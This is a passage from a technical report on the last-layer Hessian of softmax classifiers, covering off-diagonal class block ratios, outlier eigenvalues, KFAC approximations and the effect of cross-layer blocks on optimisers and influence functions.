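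Because the vectors μ_c are perpendicular, the squared Frobenius norm of a block is the sum of the squared coefficients of the matrices μ_c μ_cᵀ. For small e, the coefficients in the diagonal block of class i, leaving out a common factor 1/C, are

- e from the examples of class i
- e/(C − 1) from the examples of each of the other C − 1 classes

The squared norm is e² + e²/(C − 1) = e² C/(C − 1). In the off-diagonal block for classes i and j, the examples of i and those of j each contribute a coefficient of size e/(C − 1). Examples of other classes contribute only terms of order e², which are negligible. The squared norm is 2e²/(C − 1)², and dividing gives

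block ratio ≈ √(2 / (C(C − 1)))

The error e cancels. For ten classes the ratio is 0.149, and exact values for larger errors approach it quickly:

| Error e | Norm of diagonal block | Norm of off-diagonal block | Block ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (all classes equal) | 0.0285 | 0.0032 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.0295 | 0.0040 | 0.136 |
| 0.1 | 0.0096 | 0.0014 | 0.148 |
| 0.01 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 | 0.149 |

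Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 makes both the diagonal and off-diagonal blocks about nine times smaller, so the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal size barely changes. Over the whole range, this ratio rises by a third from 1/(C − 1) at zero weights. For large C it is about 1.4/C, so the off-diagonal blocks remain small relative to the diagonal blocks.

### Two classes that compete only with each other

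Now suppose the network confuses classes i and j only with each other. On examples of class i, it gives i probability 1 − e and j probability e, and on examples of class j it does the reverse. It gives all other classes zero on these examples, and gives i and j zero on examples of other classes. Then p_i p_j = p_i(1 − p_i) on every example, so H_ij = −H_ii. The ratio for this pair is 1 for any e and any C, as in a two-class problem.

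The general case lies between these extremes. If each class has k regular rivals that share its errors evenly, and rivalry is mutual, the same calculation gives a ratio of √(2/(k(k + 1))) for a pair of rivals, which is 1 for one rival, 0.58 for two, 0.26 for five and 0.07 for twenty. For classes that aren't rivals, the ratio goes to zero as e does. The perpendicular features affect only the constant. If all examples had the same feature vector, the ratio for rivals would be 1/k. The ratio therefore depends more on the number of classes that compete for an example than on C.

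*Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the softmax curvature of a single example. It defines an effective number of competitors, which is about k when the probability on wrong classes is spread evenly over k of them and isn't determined by the total number of classes. Its faster approximation merges all wrong classes into one competitor. The approximation is exact when there are two classes or when a single wrong class receives all the error.

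For the Hessian of a whole training set, the size of the off-diagonal blocks also depends on whether the same rivals recur. Suppose each example has one rival, which is equally often any of the other classes. For small e, the average blocks are then the same as with an even spread, and the ratio is again about 1.4/C. A large off-diagonal block requires two classes that are often rivals, such as cats and dogs in a set of photographs.

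Hidden neurons can become more strongly coupled during training, even with many classes. At initialisation, the covariance of two neurons' outgoing weights mostly cancels because it averages over all C classes. A confident network puts nearly all the probability on the true class, so the covariance for one example depends largely on two weights, and terms can cancel only across examples of different classes.

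This cancellation fails if the classes have perpendicular inputs. In that case, if the outgoing weights still look like independent Gaussian numbers and each ReLU neuron is active on a random half of the classes, the block ratio is about 0.29 for any large C, compared with 0.07 for 100 classes when all probabilities are equal. Real inputs overlap and trained weights aren't independent, so this indicates only the direction of the change. A rise of this size would be hard to notice in Dong and colleagues' pictures, where the neuron blocks remain visible throughout training.

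### What this suggests for language models

The last-layer Hessian of a trained language model may have a few large off-diagonal blocks in each row and many tiny ones, because the model often puts most of its probability on a few tokens. After "She poured herself a cup of", for example, "tea" and "coffee" may take most of it. The trace of block (i, j), divided by the trace of diagonal block i, is the share of token i's competition that comes from token j, with each example weighted by the squared length of its features. If "coffee" accounts for a quarter of the competition that "tea" faces, this ratio is 0.25, whether the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens or 128,000.

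In some contexts, the probability is spread over many more tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) reports the entropy, a measure of this spread, of Llama-3.1-8B's next-token probabilities on web text. The entropy varied greatly and exceeded 5 in a non-negligible number of contexts. An entropy of 5 corresponds to an even choice among about 150 tokens if the unit is nats, or 32 if it is bits. In such contexts, each pair of tokens contributes little to its off-diagonal block.

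The existing measurements mostly test evenly spread errors, because Kunstner and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both used labels unrelated to the inputs. The worked example predicts small off-diagonal class blocks, like those they found, when there are 500 classes or more. A test on real classes would compare the block for cats and dogs with the one for cats and trucks in a network trained on CIFAR-10. It would need only the network's features and predicted probabilities for each image.

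## Are the small blocks and the large eigenvalues the same phenomenon?

The small blocks and the large eigenvalues are different properties, but in a softmax classifier both depend on the curvature of the softmax. Dong and colleagues call block structure and spectrum "rather orthogonal" topics, because either can change without the other. Rotating the weight axes scrambles the blocks but preserves every eigenvalue, and a block-diagonal matrix can have any eigenvalues. This is true of matrices in general, but the last layer of a classifier has fixed axes and an exact formula for its blocks, so it is possible to calculate how closely the two properties are related there. The last-layer calculations below are original to this report.

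### Small blocks that cancel a whole direction

For any example, the probabilities of the classes other than i add up to 1 − p_i, so

p_i(1 − p_i) = Σ_j≠i p_i p_j

Multiplying by h hᵀ and averaging over the examples turns this into a statement about class blocks. The blocks in each row add up to zero:

H_ii + Σ_j≠i H_ij = 0

This holds for any weights and any data. However small each off-diagonal block is, they sum to the negative of the diagonal block.

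Suppose every probability is 1/C, as it is when all weights are zero. Split the last-layer Hessian into its diagonal blocks, D, and its off-diagonal blocks, O. The size of O relative to D then depends on how one measures it:

| Classes | One block of O against one of D | All of O against all of D, Frobenius norm | All of O against all of D, operator norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 |
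| 100 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 128,000 | 0.000008 | 0.0028 | 1 |

The first ratio is 1/(C − 1). The second is 1/√(C − 1), because each row has C − 1 off-diagonal blocks and their squared norms add. The third is exactly 1 for any C, because the loss is flat along directions that add the same vector to the weights of every class. The diagonal blocks alone give these directions positive curvature, and the off-diagonal blocks cancel all of it.

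Dropping O therefore adds curvature along the flat directions, but this does little harm to an optimiser. The gradient for w_i is the average of (p_i − y_i) h, and these gradients sum to zero over the classes, so the full gradient has no component along those directions.

In the other directions, the error has a limit. If a small change to the weights moves logit i of an example by v_i, the curvature of that example's loss along the change is

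Σ_i<j p_i p_j (v_i − v_j)²

and the diagonal blocks alone give

Σ_i<j p_i p_j (v_i² + v_j²)

Since (v_i − v_j)² is never more than 2(v_i² + v_j²), the true curvature is at most twice the curvature given by the diagonal blocks D. A Newton step divides the gradient by the curvature, so a step that uses D alone can be up to twice as long as it should be. With two classes it is exactly twice as long, and in the quadratic approximation it lands at the same loss on the other side of the minimum. With C equally probable classes the factor is C/(C − 1), so the step is 11 per cent too long for ten classes and 1 per cent too long for a hundred.

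### The eigenvalues of the ten-class example

Small blocks don't determine the outliers. We can compute both in the ten-class example used earlier, where every class has its own feature vector and the network spreads its error e evenly over the wrong classes. With ten features, the network's last layer has 100 weights.

Because the feature vectors are perpendicular, the examples of class c affect only the ten weights that read feature vector c, one weight for each output. Listing the weights in this order makes the Hessian exactly block-diagonal. Its blocks are the softmax curvatures of the ten classes, each divided by ten, and their eigenvalues are easy to find. For e = 0.1 they are:

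| Eigenvalue | How many | What the direction changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0100 | C = 10 | the true class's logit against all the others |
| 0.0011 | C(C − 2) = 80 | one wrong class's logit against another's |
| 0 | C = 10 | all logits together |

The outlier eigenvalues equal e(1 − e)/(C − 1) and the mini-bulk eigenvalues equal e/(C(C − 1)), so the outliers are C(1 − e) = 9 times as large. The eigenvalues add up to 0.1889. Papyan's theorem for a softmax layer gives the same two values if the class means have length one and the noise is ignored.

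Papyan assigns the same three counts to the class-related parts of G, with C eigenvalues for G_class, C(C − 2) for G_cross and the last C for G_own. The third assignment isn't quite right. In the example, G_own contributes 0.001 of each outlier's 0.01, and G_class contributes the other 0.009. The last C eigenvalues are zero in any network, because the extended gradients of each class, weighted by the probabilities, add up to zero. Papyan's plots leave these eigenvalues out because they are below 10⁻⁴.

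Changing only the probabilities separates the two regularities:

| Predictions | Block ratio | Nonzero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| All classes equal (e = 0.9) | 0.11 | 90 at 0.0100 |
| Error of 0.1, spread evenly | 0.15 | 10 at 0.0100, 80 at 0.0011 |
| Error of 0.1, all on one rival | 1 for rivals, 0 for other pairs | 10 at 0.0180 |

In the first row, the off-diagonal blocks are at their smallest and there are no outliers, because all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. In the last row, the classes form five pairs, and the network confuses each class only with its partner. There are ten outliers, although the blocks between partners are as large as the diagonal ones.

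The second row, which is closest to an ordinary trained classifier, has both small off-diagonal blocks and large outlying eigenvalues. Deleting the off-diagonal blocks leaves ten eigenvalues at 0.0090 and ninety at 0.0011. The ten outliers remain but are 10 per cent smaller, and each diagonal block has one, along the feature vector of that block's class. Each block has an outlier because training concentrates the curvature of block i on the examples of class i, as in the assignment mechanism of Kunstner and colleagues. The small off-diagonal blocks only keep the outliers of different blocks from mixing much.

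### Ten outliers or nine

Real feature vectors aren't perpendicular, because ReLU features share a large common component. Suppose the ten feature vectors still have length one, but every two of them have cosine similarity ρ. The probabilities stay as before, with e = 0.1. The largest eigenvalues are then:

| ρ | Nine eigenvalues | Tenth eigenvalue | Next largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0011 |
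| 0.5 | 0.0138 | 0.0050 | 0.0022 |
| 0.9 | 0.0195 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |

The tenth eigenvalue is exactly 0.01 × (1 − ρ). Moving the weights along its eigenvector raises every class's logit on that class's own examples. The shared component can't contribute to this eigenvalue, because it would raise all ten logits equally on every example, which doesn't change the loss. The other nine directions raise some classes' logits and lower others'. The shared component increases the curvature along these directions, because through it each class's weights affect the examples of every class.

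Counting outliers therefore gives C when the features are perpendicular and C − 1 when they overlap strongly. At ρ = 0.9, the tenth eigenvalue is nearly twenty times smaller than the first nine and only twice as large as the eleventh. The block ratio changes little, falling from 0.15 to 0.11 as ρ goes from 0 to 1.

This calculation favours Vigna and Bontemps on a point where the evidence seemed to favour Papyan. In this model, as they claim, the direction of the overall average corresponds to the smallest of the C outliers. Papyan attributes the largest outlier to the overall average, but the plots that single it out show features, backpropagated errors and weights. The discussion of C and C − 1 above wrongly implied that they show G itself. The shared component does produce the largest eigenvalue in the features, so both accounts can be right about different matrices. The model doesn't fully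 explain the ResNet-50 measurement, though, since it predicts nine clear outliers and Vigna and Bontemps found eight.

The model also reproduces the effect of subtracting the shared component, as batch normalisation does. At ρ = 0.9, subtracting it removes nine tenths of the features' squared length. The nine large eigenvalues fall from 0.0195 to 0.0010, the same value as the tenth. In a real network, the scatter between examples would then easily hide them.

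### Approximating a layer's block

Besides replacing each layer's own block with a single Kronecker product, KFAC discards the cross-layer blocks. It doesn't discard the off-diagonal class blocks. In the ten-class example, one can compare the effect of its Kronecker product with that of keeping only the diagonal class blocks:

| Matrix | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Exact last-layer Hessian | 10 at 0.0100, 80 at 0.0011, 10 at 0 |
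| Diagonal class blocks only | 10 at 0.0090, 90 at 0.0011 |
| KFAC | 90 at 0.0021, 10 at 0 |

KFAC preserves the flat directions but not the separate eigenvalue levels, because it mixes one class's features with another's errors and so spreads the outliers over all ninety nonzero eigenvalues. Papyan's class-by-class correction is exact in this example, but Papyan compared only spectra and didn't train a network with it, so its value as an optimiser remains unknown.

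Some methods use the finer blocks directly. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015), which introduced KFAC, mentions an earlier method, TONGA, in which each block holds the weights of a single neuron. Dong and colleagues point to Adam-mini, an optimiser that uses the near-block-diagonal structure to halve Adam's memory use.

### Discarding the blocks between layers

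An optimiser that uses curvature multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix, so an approximation has to be accurate for the inverse. Martens and Grosse plotted the matrix and its inverse for a small network. The matrix wasn't close to block-diagonal by layer, and keeping only its diagonal blocks approximated it poorly. But inverting those blocks gave a reasonably good approximation of the true inverse, whose large entries lay mostly in the diagonal blocks and the blocks of neighbouring layers. Also keeping the neighbouring blocks of the inverse made the approximation significantly better.

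A 3 × 3 example shows how this can happen. Let three layers have one weight each, with correlations that halve at every step:

| Matrix | | | Inverse | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.67 | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.67 | 1.33 |

The first and third layers are coupled only through the second, so the block linking them is zero in the matrix's inverse but not in the matrix itself. Similarly, in a network, information about the gradient reaches a layer only through its neighbours.

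The opposite happens for the class blocks of the softmax. Suppose a hundred classes have equal probabilities, one feature equals 1, and 0.001 is added to the diagonal, as optimisers commonly do to make a matrix invertible. The off-diagonal entries are then 0.9 per cent the size of the diagonal ones, but in the inverse they are 9 per cent, and they approach 100 per cent as the added number shrinks. All the extra coupling comes from the flat direction, along which the gradient is zero. So a small block ratio in a matrix is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small block ratio in its inverse.

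Training experiments have given conflicting results on whether keeping the cross-layer blocks helps. Koroko, Anciaux-Sedrakian and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis and Comparison of Two-Level KFAC Methods for Training Deep Neural Networks*, added a coarse description of the interactions between layers to KFAC. This brought the updates closer to those of the full matrix, but it didn't improve training and often made it worse. They concluded that the cross-layer blocks can safely be discarded. Tselepidis and colleagues had earlier reported a benefit from a similar correction, but Koroko and colleagues argue that its formula was inconsistent and that the network used to test it was too simple. They also cite Benzing's finding that KFAC trains networks better than the full matrix does. If this is right, a less accurate matrix can train networks better, so training speed is a poor measure of how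 accurately a method approximates curvature.

*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* found a modest benefit from keeping the cross-layer blocks of the Gauss-Newton matrix. In its language-model experiments at the largest batches, the full matrix needed 54 steps and the layerwise version, which discards those blocks, needed 78. SOAP, a practical optimiser that approximates each layer's curvature with less computation, needed 292. Other differences between the optimisers may account for part of the 214-step gap between SOAP and the layerwise version. The 24-step gap may overstate the benefit of the cross-layer blocks, because the layerwise version used settings tuned for the full matrix, apart from the line search.

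Estimating how individual training examples affect a network's predictions is a stricter test. Influence functions use the inverse Hessian to predict how removing an example and retraining would change an output. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) computed exact Hessians for small tanh networks trained on 8 × 8 images of digits. They then simplified the matrix in stages, from the Hessian to G, to the layer blocks of G, to a version of KFAC with corrected eigenvalues, and then to KFAC. At each stage they measured the error of the inverse and how well the predicted influences ranked the effects of retraining on random halves of the data.

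The table gives the share of the total error, and of the total loss in ranking quality, that came from discarding the cross-layer blocks in networks 16 neurons wide:

| Depth | Epochs | Share of error | Share of lost quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7% | 9% |
| 4 | 100 | 9% | 25% |
| 8 | 100 | 13% | 26% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8% | 47% |

At every depth, most of the error in the matrix came from the Kronecker products inside the layers. After long training, the cross-layer blocks accounted for only 8 per cent of the error but nearly half of the lost quality. A small error can therefore matter a great deal when it falls in directions that the application uses.

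The same happened with the residual term E. After 10 epochs, dropping it caused under 4 per cent of the error but 72 per cent of the lost quality. After 1,000 epochs, dropping it caused only 5 per cent of the lost quality. Hong and colleagues caution that these networks are small, and that they inverted the matrices by ignoring every eigenvalue below 10⁻⁴ without testing other thresholds. That choice could affect the results, because many of a Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero.
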